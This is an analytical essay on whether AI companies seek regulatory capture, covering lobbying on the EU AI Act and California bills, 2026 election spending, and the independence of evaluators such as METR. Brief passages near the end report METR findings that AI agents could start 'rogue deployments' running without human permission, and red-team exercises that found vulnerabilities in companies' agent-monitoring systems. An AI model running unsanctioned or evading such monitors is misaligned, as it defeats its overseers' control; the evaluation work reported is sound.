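A company that wants no regulation can oppose a bill by saying that it would only help large companies. *Reverse regulatory capture* gives this tactic its name and recommends that anyone who distrusts a company that asks for rules also distrust one that asks for none. Wei and colleagues likewise question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from corporate actors who seem to benefit from them. Their examples include posts and essays by Andreessen and LeCun.

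Tegmark made the argument directly against LeCun, writing in a post that snark and corporate lobbying could not refute the case for existential risk. LeCun replied in his October post that the three executives were the ones doing the lobbying. In another post that year, which Wei and colleagues cite, Tegmark used the phrase "Classic regulatory capture" and accused AI companies of "trying to repeat the same trick". Both men made the same accusation, but LeCun used it to resist rules on AI models and Tegmark used it to defend them.

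The dispute soon turned to a specific law, the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy proposed that the act leave out foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* said that this was presumably meant to protect two European developers, Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. According to Fortune (2023), Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until the year before, was leading the company's lobbying. Tegmark told him on X that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolios.

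LeCun defended O. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus declared Tegmark the winner on regulation and said that LeCun had no plausible argument there, "just a hope that everything turn out alright". Marcus was himself urging readers to lobby for the rules, so he was not a neutral judge.

A former minister seeking an exemption for his own company is stronger evidence of industry influence than LeCun offered against Hinton or Bengio. But Mistral and Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with OpenAI, so this was hardly a case of incumbents shutting out rivals. Any capture would have meant weaker rules, and the exemption would have covered OpenAI too. The final Act does impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, so the lobbying largely failed and does not count as capture.

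Pointing to LeCun's employer has the same weakness as the original charge, because it questions a motive without answering the arguments. LeCun had not relied on motive alone, and The Decoder quotes him telling Tegmark that he had made "lots of arguments" that the doomsday scenarios were "preposterous". An advocate who complains of the genetic fallacy has to answer those arguments.

### Rules designed to resist capture

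Some safety advocates have treated capture as a danger in their own proposals. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that Howard criticized, discusses licensing as one option and lists capture among its possible unintended consequences. It argues that regulators need expertise from the private companies at the technological frontier, so rules based on those companies' advice may favour them at society's expense. It also warns that licensing could centralize power in the companies that hold licences, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when regulators have enough expertise.

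Anderljung and colleagues suggest four safeguards against capture:

- involving many different interest groups in writing the rules
- relying on independent experts and reassessing the rules regularly
- making former regulators wait before they work for a company they regulated
- rotating the roles of an agency's staff

They also want governments to hire more people who understand advanced AI, to subsidize small developers' compliance costs, and to seek detailed advice from academics and civil society before carrying out any of the proposals.

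Three of the white paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A critic may find it suspicious that company employees helped write a proposal for licensing, but those employees also put their names to a warning about their employers' influence. The paper also thanks Howard himself for feedback. This openness counts in the paper's favour, though the warning does not itself prevent capture.

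The safeguards have drawbacks that the white paper does not explore. A waiting period may discourage AI specialists from joining an agency if it keeps them out of the industry afterwards, and rotation reassigns staff just as they come to understand their subject. Both could worsen the shortage of expertise that Anderljung and colleagues consider a cause of capture.

Most of the safeguards also apply only once an agency exists. In interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts most often said that the industry exerts influence through agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), advocacy (13) and academia (10). A company can use all three to influence a legislature before an agency exists. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend broader changes, including independent funding for AI research and policy work, stricter transparency and ethics requirements, and better access to policymakers for civil society.

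Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025) is more pessimistic. Metcalf defines capture as the use of economic or political power to turn regulations into a means of unjust enrichment. He argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, describes the harms and injustices that would probably result, and criticizes several proposed remedies. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, he attributes the danger to the technology's complexity, the high stakes and the concentration of power in a few large companies, and finds the existing remedies insufficient or underdeveloped.

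When the stakes are high, politicians find it awkward to vote against anything labeled "safety". The summary also cites surveys in which 62% to 79% of the public supported regulating AI, so companies that want regulation for commercial gain have many sincere supporters to draw on. Industry concentration is less clearly a problem, because a few companies are also easier to monitor.

Metcalf wrote that only a few authors had tried to raise the alarm about capture in AI safety. Investors and open-source developers had been making the accusation for two years, but he is right that few people had examined the problem in detail. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* has since searched 100 articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture. But these are mostly signs of influence, and counting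 them cannot show which rules ended up worse for the public.

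## What the AI companies have lobbied for

The companies' letters, meetings and donations often show what they wanted from government, whereas signs of influence do not. Every form of the capture charge implies something about which laws a company will support and which it will oppose.

### What each explanation predicts

If the leading developers want rules that keep competitors out, they should support laws with low thresholds and fixed costs, which burden small firms most.

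If AI companies want weak rules, they would likely praise regulation in general but oppose particular bills, often in private. They would also likely seek protection from lawsuits and ask Congress to preempt (override) state laws, especially when no federal law would replace them.

If AI companies sincerely fear the technology, they should support rules that bind them more than anyone else, including rules that require them to do things they do not already do.

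These predictions overlap. A company that hoped to shut out start-ups might also oppose a law with a high threshold, because the law would burden it but not them. The amendments a company asks for are therefore better evidence than its opposition. It would ask legislators to lower the threshold if it wanted a barrier, and to cut the duties if it wanted weak rules. Support for a law can be just as ambiguous. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors "to be operating at that level".

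The main positions since 2022 are these:

| Date | Company or donor | Measure | Position | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 2022 | OpenAI | EU AI Act | Asked that general-purpose models not count as high-risk | Weak rules |
| Summer 2024 | Anthropic | California SB 1047 | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said benefits likely outweighed costs | Mixed |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed it and asked for federal rules | Weak rules |
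| August 2024 | Google, Meta | SB 1047 | Raised concerns with its sponsor | Weak rules |
| August 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 | Opposed it | Weak rules, or none |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Federal preemption | Proposed voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws | Weak rules |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | California SB 53 | Supported it | Sincere concern, or making rivals match its practices |
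| September 2025 | OpenAI | SB 53 | Said after it passed that it could "live with it" | Unclear |
| 2025–2026 | Meta | State AI laws | Set up a political committee to counter them | Weak rules |
| 2025–2026 | OpenAI's president, Andreessen Horowitz | State AI laws | Funded a committee that wants one federal framework | Weak rules |
| 2026 | Anthropic | State and federal AI laws | Funded a committee that wants stricter rules | Sincere concern, or making rivals match its practices |
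| September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | National rules | Called for regulation and independent testing before release | Depends on the bill |

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the official record, the employees worried that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would bring strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

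In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it accepted that people could put the model to high-risk uses. It objected to an amendment that would have covered any system whose text or images could pass as human work. It also wanted exceptions in education and employment, so that systems that drafted job descriptions, or exam questions for a teacher to edit, would not count as high-risk. The company asked for permission to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for an official assessment.

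The request about updates has an obvious safety rationale, since a slow approval could leave a known flaw in place. Most of the other requests would have only reduced OpenAI's duties. Microsoft and Google had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever applies AI to a high-risk use, not on the often larger company that builds the model. A recruitment agency, for example, would then bear costs that OpenAI avoided. But new developers of general-purpose models would avoid those costs too, so competing with OpenAI would have been no harder.

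The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment OpenAI disliked. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an advocacy group. But Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's paper contributed. It is also debatable whether the public lost, because Parliament created a separate category for foundation models, with lighter duties that included risk assessments. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported this. The documents are good evidence that OpenAI sought lighter rules, but they give less support to the charge that it captured the Act.

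OpenAI also said it had commented at the policymakers' request. Its white paper came eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, so the company might have changed its mind in between. However, the same month he testified, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to let legislators make them "a regulatory floor". He meant this as a charge of hypocrisy, but it also counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted an entry barrier. A company that already takes expensive precautions and wants to burden newcomers should welcome a law requiring the same precautions of everyone.

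### Five positions on SB 1047

SB 1047 allows the best comparison because several companies took positions on it within weeks of each other. The bill's main duties applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill in a letter to Senator Wiener dated 21 August. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that risks such as biological and nuclear weapons were national security matters, which federal agencies understood better than California's. He preferred federal policy to "a patchwork of state laws" and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to enforcement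 by the state's Attorney General and a state board. But he did not object to the duties to test models and write a safety protocol, and he proposed no amendments.

If OpenAI objected only to a state setting the rules, it should have supported similar duties in a federal law. Kwon wrote that members of Congress had introduced bills to regulate frontier models. The three he said OpenAI supported would give the US AI Safety Institute a firmer legal basis, widen access to research resources and pay for AI education. As he described them, none would require a developer to do anything. Wider access to research resources would, if anything, help OpenAI's potential competitors. Kwon did not repeat the request for licences that Altman had made to the Senate 15 months earlier.

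In the first of its two letters, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The Center for AI Safety, which was not neutral because its political arm had co-sponsored the bill, lists the requested changes in *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Anthropic wanted the state to seek civil penalties only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. It also wanted to remove a proposed agency for frontier models, mentions of criminal penalties, and a rule that cloud companies identify customers who buy very large amounts of computing.

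Legislators accepted many of these changes. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. He set out the arguments on each side and did not ask Newsom to sign.

Amodei approved of the threshold because it covered Anthropic and the other large laboratories while "largely exempting smaller players". He also liked the duty to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, since some companies had no protocol and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. He supported making a developer's liability for harm depend partly on how good its protocol was. He still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred,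 the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that he thought people could abuse.

Anthropic's first letter is what one would expect from a company that wanted weak rules, since penalties imposed only after harm do little to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei argued in its defence that the science was too young for prescriptive law. That is a reasonable argument against detailed rules, but a less reasonable one against penalties for a company that ignores its own protocol.

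The second letter is harder to explain as a wish for weak rules, because Amodei accepted new liability and thought the burden "feasible" for companies like his. However, he noted that the protocols resembled ones that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had. Compliance would therefore have cost Anthropic less than it would have cost a large competitor without a protocol. This is the advantage the former staffer described, but it would have been over other large developers, not start-ups.

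Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would stifle innovation, close small businesses and "let China take the lead on AI development". Because the bill had a $100 million threshold, it could harm small businesses only indirectly, mainly through the open models they build on.

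Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked for a lower threshold, but when Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it covered only the largest models.

The veto comes closest in this record to a completed case of capture by weak rules. Large companies opposed a safety bill, and the bill failed. In a poll cited by the Center for AI Safety, 82% of California voters supported its core provisions. But the bill had other opponents too. Kwon's letter cites Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress, and Mozilla, which is not a frontier developer, also asked for a veto. Showing that the result was capture would require evidence that the companies' lobbying changed Newsom's mind and that the bill would have done more good than harm.

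### SB 53 and preemption

In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI suggested a voluntary partnership in which companies would share what they learned with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Kwon had asked for federal rules to replace state ones. The 2025 proposal would have replaced state rules with voluntary cooperation, which is much stronger evidence than the letter that OpenAI wanted weak rules.

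Complying with differing state laws is harder for small companies than for OpenAI. An incumbent that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would have reason to keep this patchwork of laws, so OpenAI's campaign against it is further evidence that the company was not seeking an entry barrier.

Anthropic took the opposite side in September 2025, as the only major developer to publicly support SB 53. By 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI wanted only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic supported the stricter laws that states such as California and New York had passed.

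SB 53 applied to Anthropic, but it mostly required disclosure of practices the company already had, so Anthropic gave up little by supporting it, though OpenAI also had a safety framework and did not offer the same support.

### The campaign money of 2025 and 2026

The companies' investors and executives then took the dispute to the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate.

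Gold (2025) described three rival efforts in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Leading the Future wants a federal framework for AI instead of state laws. Meta set up its own committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First, which supports candidates who want to regulate AI.

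By June 2026 Leading the Future had received $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, and $100 million tied to a large venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* names Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors. OpenAI's head of global policy was reportedly involved in conceiving the group, though OpenAI says it is independent of the group. Anthropic gave directly to Public First Action, one of the groups opposing Leading the Future, and provided half of the $80 million it raised, according to Scripps News.

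In 2023 Andreessen warned that AI executives would seek a cartel protected from start-ups. Two years later he and OpenAI's president were funding the same campaign against state AI safety laws. His firm's stake in OpenAI gives them a common interest, but OpenAI's leaders would hardly have joined him if they had seen those laws as protection against the start-ups he backs.

Many of the advertisements praised a candidate in general terms and did not mention AI, so the committees' choice of opponents is better evidence of the policies they wanted. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the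 bill the legislature passed required AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish security protocols, report serious incidents and avoid unreasonable risks of mass casualties. The group claimed in its advertisement that Bores's approach would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. Few start-ups have $100 million in revenue, so the bill would mainly have burdened OpenAI and its largest competitors.

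Bores lost his primary in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Over the whole election, Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. These figures suggest that the safety advocates outspent the industry group, although much of the advocates' money came from an AI company.

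Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future backed, many of whom had safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that both networks also largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. The November results are therefore poor evidence of what the money bought. It may have had more effect on legislators who saw what happened to Bores and decided not to sponsor a similar bill. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said that such intimidation was the purpose.

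Donations cost more than speeches, so Anthropic's $40 million in donations suggests that it wants stricter laws enough to spend money to get them. The donations don't show why it wants those laws, and a company that helps elect legislators may hope to advise them on the details later.

### What three studies found

Researchers who have looked for regulatory capture across the whole AI industry have mostly found signs that it leads to weak rules. However, none of their methods is well suited to detecting rules that keep out new competitors.

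Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in January and February 2024, before the fight over SB 1047. They spoke with people in government, universities and civil society, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Effects on competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted that companies were seeking an entry barrier. One said that the companies had not yet succeeded commercially, so they were not trying to protect their market through regulation. An economist said that the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

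The economist's reason still applies to paperwork, but not to a licence that an official can refuse. The other reason is out of date, because by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Most of the interviewees did not believe US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues caution against calling it captured while the debate continues. Their sample was small and partly a convenience sample, and the interviews are evidence of what experts believed, not of what companies did. But several interviewees had seen the lobbying firsthand. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore support rules in public while its association opposes them. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them.

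Only four interviewees thought political donations were an important channel of influence at the time. Another expected them to become one, and two years later that prediction seems to have been right.

The AI Accountability Lab also found mostly resistance to regulation when its researchers counted 249 cases of capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, private meetings and disregard for existing laws, and two people marked the ones they saw in each article. The arguments they recorded most often were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Seven articles included complaints about inconsistent rules, which resemble OpenAI's objection to a patchwork.

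The design partly explains this result. The list has no separate entry for supporting a strict rule to burden competitors, so the readers could easily have missed an attempt to build an entry barrier. Many of the cases concern copyright, privacy or antitrust law and have little to do with AI safety.

The frequencies are also unreliable. The researchers took 25 of the articles from a collection they had made themselves and the other 75 from Reuters. They found lobbying in 40% of their own selection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Before the two readers discussed their answers and agreed on a final version, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. The count is useful as a catalogue of tactics, but the researchers say it does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

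*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined a more formal channel, the written comments that US agencies invite on proposed rules. Experts have worried that companies could use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical evidence that nobody else can check. The study collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, including 709 from businesses, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

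Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organization. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies included more than twice as many citations as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Trade associations cited laws more than three times as often as individual companies did, which again suggests companies leave some of the work to them. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

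This is evidence against one way of capturing an agency. It doesn't show whether companies asked for strict or weak rules, because Tran and colleagues did not record what the commenters wanted. Their business category also includes firms that do not develop AI. Companies that can meet privately with a senator also have less need to cite sources in their comments.

### Which explanation fits each company

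OpenAI's record up to the summer of 2026 best fits capture through weak rules. It asked the EU for lighter duties, opposed SB 1047, proposed federal preemption of state laws in exchange for only voluntary cooperation, and did no more than accept SB 53 after it had passed. Altman's 2023 request for licences is the main evidence that the company sought an entry barrier, but there is little sign that it pursued licensing when it had actual bills to discuss.

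Meta fits the same explanation more simply, because it asked for less regulation both publicly and privately. Google probably fits it too, though the evidence is weaker, consisting of its lobbying on the EU's AI Act and a letter of concern about SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz openly wants few rules.

Anthropic's motives are the hardest to judge. It has supported laws that its competitors opposed, spent heavily to elect people who would pass more of them, and accepted liability that OpenAI did not. Amodei has since opposed broad preemption and a shield from lawsuits. These actions are more consistent with sincere concern than with a desire for weak rules. But the company also worked to soften SB 1047, and the laws it supports mostly require what it already does, so its conduct is also consistent with a wish to make other large developers bear the same costs. Support for an expensive requirement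 that Anthropic does not yet meet would help distinguish sincere concern from that wish.

None of these records matches David Sacks's description of a company using state laws to crush start-ups. Anthropic praised the high threshold in SB 1047. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said the industry had tried to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

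### The change of tone in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. This was a real change for OpenAI, which had proposed a voluntary partnership 18 months earlier. An Anthropic spokesperson said, accurately, that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

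Brockman moved in the same direction that month, backing out of giving another $25 million to Leading the Future's network, according to a New York Times report cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Popular Information had earlier put his commitment at $50 million, so he seems to have paid half. He may have changed his mind about regulation or decided that an unpopular industry was wasting its money.

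Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal government's AI testing centre, pointed out that the companies were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from that centre. Stosz now works for an evaluator, so he has a stake in the outcome, but his observation is easy to check against the companies' proposals. If Congress wrote this arrangement into law and used it to override stricter state laws, OpenAI's request for mandatory rules would have led to weak ones.

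Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, said instead that the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" against competitors and using safety as the reason. In his account, the companies present themselves as the safest bet to attract investors and deals with suppliers of computing power, which leaves less for smaller competitors. That may be bad for competition, but it is not regulatory capture because it does not depend on any law.

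A legal requirement to pass a test before release would be different, because whoever ran the test could keep a competitor's model off the market. This makes the entry-barrier charge more plausible in late 2026 than at any time since Altman's testimony. But nobody has written such a rule, and calling for one carried little risk in September, when President Trump had made clear that he saw no need for new regulation.

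Democrats won the House in November, and Scott Wiener is one of the incoming members. If he introduces a federal version of SB 1047, OpenAI will not be able to object that such regulation should be federal.

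## How independent the advocates and evaluators are of the companies

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted outside experts to test their models. Critics replied that the most likely testers were not really outsiders. In their view, the people who campaign for AI safety, advise legislators about it and inspect the companies share funders, friends and former employers with the companies and their staff. A company with such allies could influence a rule without lobbying for it.

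### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology fellows in government. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also had links to the leading AI developers, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and a seat on OpenAI's board, which its co-founder Holden Karnofsky held for several years. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress to focus on distant catastrophes and on licensing rules that would favour those developers.

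Politico showed who paid the fellows, but not what Congress did differently because of them. Congressional offices have few technical staff, so they often take fellows paid by outside organizations, and they are free to ignore the fellows' advice. Better evidence would be a clause that a fellow wrote, that helped OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the legislator would not otherwise have proposed. Congress has passed no licensing law, so there was no captured policy by Wei and colleagues' definition. But the reporting did identify a real weakness, because a fellow who hopes for a later job at a think tank with the same funder has a reason to adopt that funder's priorities, even if nobody asks him to.

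### The charge against METR

Three years later, the charge was aimed at the companies' outside evaluators instead of legislators' advisers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as an example. METR is a Berkeley non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

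The conservative commentator Erick Erickson argued in a Townhall column that Anthropic's owners also fund the movement that demands the company's regulation, and that a new federal agency would take its experts from non-profits with the same donors. He disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, added a chain of personal ties from METR through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky to the Amodei family.

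Public records settle most of these claims. The main records are METR's account of its funding, Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large funding round, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

| Alleged link | Status | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz invested in Anthropic | Confirmed | Anthropic named him among the investors in its 2021 round |
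| Moskovitz led that round | Disputed | Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor |
| Moskovitz has spent over $1 billion on AI safety advocacy | Unsupported | Erickson does not separate advocacy from research |
| Tallinn invested in Anthropic and helps fund METR | Confirmed | METR lists money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's giving |
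| Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei | Confirmed | He joined in 2025 and has disclosed the marriage himself |
| Open Philanthropy funds METR | Unsupported | It is not among the supporters METR names, though it gave about $1.5 million in 2022 to the organization METR then belonged to |
| METR takes no money from AI companies | Confirmed by METR's own account | It does use free access to their models |
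| Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion to evaluate it | Disputed | Anthropic pays Accenture, but $1 billion is the least that each firm expects to invest over five years |

The Open Philanthropy claim could still be true, because METR's list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which combine several donors' money. But the chain of ties that The American Conservative describes depends on that claim.

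Sacks's remark about investors has more support than his allies noticed. METR also lists as donors Schmidt Sciences, whose founder, Eric Schmidt, took part in Anthropic's 2021 round, and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has bought Anthropic shares. Other donors, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, have no obvious stake in Anthropic. METR doesn't publish the amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its budget comes from Anthropic's shareholders. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra, who is on its technical staff, used to oversee AI grants at Open Philanthropy.

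METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It now also refuses donations from anyone employed at a frontier developer. Barnes had earlier said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She also said that free access to the companies' models gave METR a conflicting incentive, and METR still has that access.

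### Money, outlook and access

A tie to a company can affect an evaluator's judgement through money, shared beliefs or the need for the company's cooperation, and each of these would leave different evidence.

Money would affect an evaluator's independence if the evaluator's income or savings depended on the company's success. The evidence would be shareholdings, fees, later jobs at the company, or gentler treatment of a company whose investors fund the evaluator. Coefficient Giving has rules to address this risk and says its staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list, which limits what they can gain. The more important question is whether Moskovitz and Tallinn use their grants to raise the value of their shares.

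Their grants don't fit that motive well. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn have both supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the work that Anthropic's value depends on. Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was asking legislators to weaken the bill. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. The motive also fits poorly with Erickson's own example, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Erickson presents the resignation as part of a campaign, partly because Coxon once had a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Erickson notes that it was expected to list hostility to AI among the risks to investors. A shareholder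 who wanted a high price is unlikely to have chosen that month to publicize a former employee's warning.

Shared beliefs are a more plausible influence. In a discussion on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, the writer Jasmine Sun said that the left had long distrusted safety advocates as members of the same Silicon Valley "tribe" as the AI developers. People who have worked together and read the same forums may agree on what to look for and so overlook the same things. A gap in what they examine would be evidence of this. METR studies whether people could lose control of AI and does not claim to test for discrimination or the treatment of workers. If Congress relied on METR alone, the harms that AI ethics scholars study would go unexamined.

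However, under Sacks's version of the charge, METR would have to exaggerate the danger of AI in general while going easy on Anthropic to help it shut out rivals. An evaluator that exaggerated in this way should find alarming risks nearly everywhere, but METR's findings have been more moderate. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

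The strongest evidence that evaluators depend on the companies concerns access. An evaluator that offends a company may not be invited back. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and evaluations, of which 19 were partnerships with the companies concerned. The other three involved no company and covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish the weights. METR could test those models without permission, but it needs OpenAI's or Anthropic's help to study an unreleased model or a company's internal controls. Allowing evaluators to work independently is therefore an argument for open weights, separate from any argument about competition.

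METR has been unusually frank about the effect on its own work. For the 2026 risk report, it let each company withdraw without public notice at any time before the company approved the use of its private information. It was slow to object to redactions and mentioned them only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it "refrained from making an unflattering claim" that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Any careful researcher would drop a claim she could not defend, but readers cannot check claims that were never published, and METR said that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced these judgements.

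### Criticism and silence

METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on the risk that AI would take over its own research, and used a staff survey as evidence. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic was expected to revise its report, and in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR no longer objected to how the evidence was presented but still asked for a better survey.

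According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. METR thus found weaknesses at both companies, but two exercises are too few to show whether it treats them equally.

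The most awkward finding for Anthropic came on 5 November 2026, when METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Amodei had called for the industry to slow down less than two months before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He explained that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Both reasons are credible, but a company with something to hide could also give them.

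Campaigners have also opposed Anthropic. In October 2025 some commentators urged safety advocates to accept a federal law that overrode state AI laws in return for rules on frontier models. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* warned that such a broad deal would vindicate critics who thought the advocates were "in bed with industry". A year later Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that combined new federal rules with limits on state law. After the draft leaked, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, criticized it publicly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replied to Calvin at length and listed costly decisions that Anthropic had made for safety.

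OpenAI has treated some advocates as adversaries. In 2025 it sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticized it, including Encode.

A contract with an AI company did keep one evaluator silent about that company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wrote a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath with OpenAI's money, but disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a model's high score on the test. Epoch later said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder. Moskovitz's money had no apparent part in this, although Epoch AI's *Funders* lists over $34 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025.

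### Evaluators inside the companies

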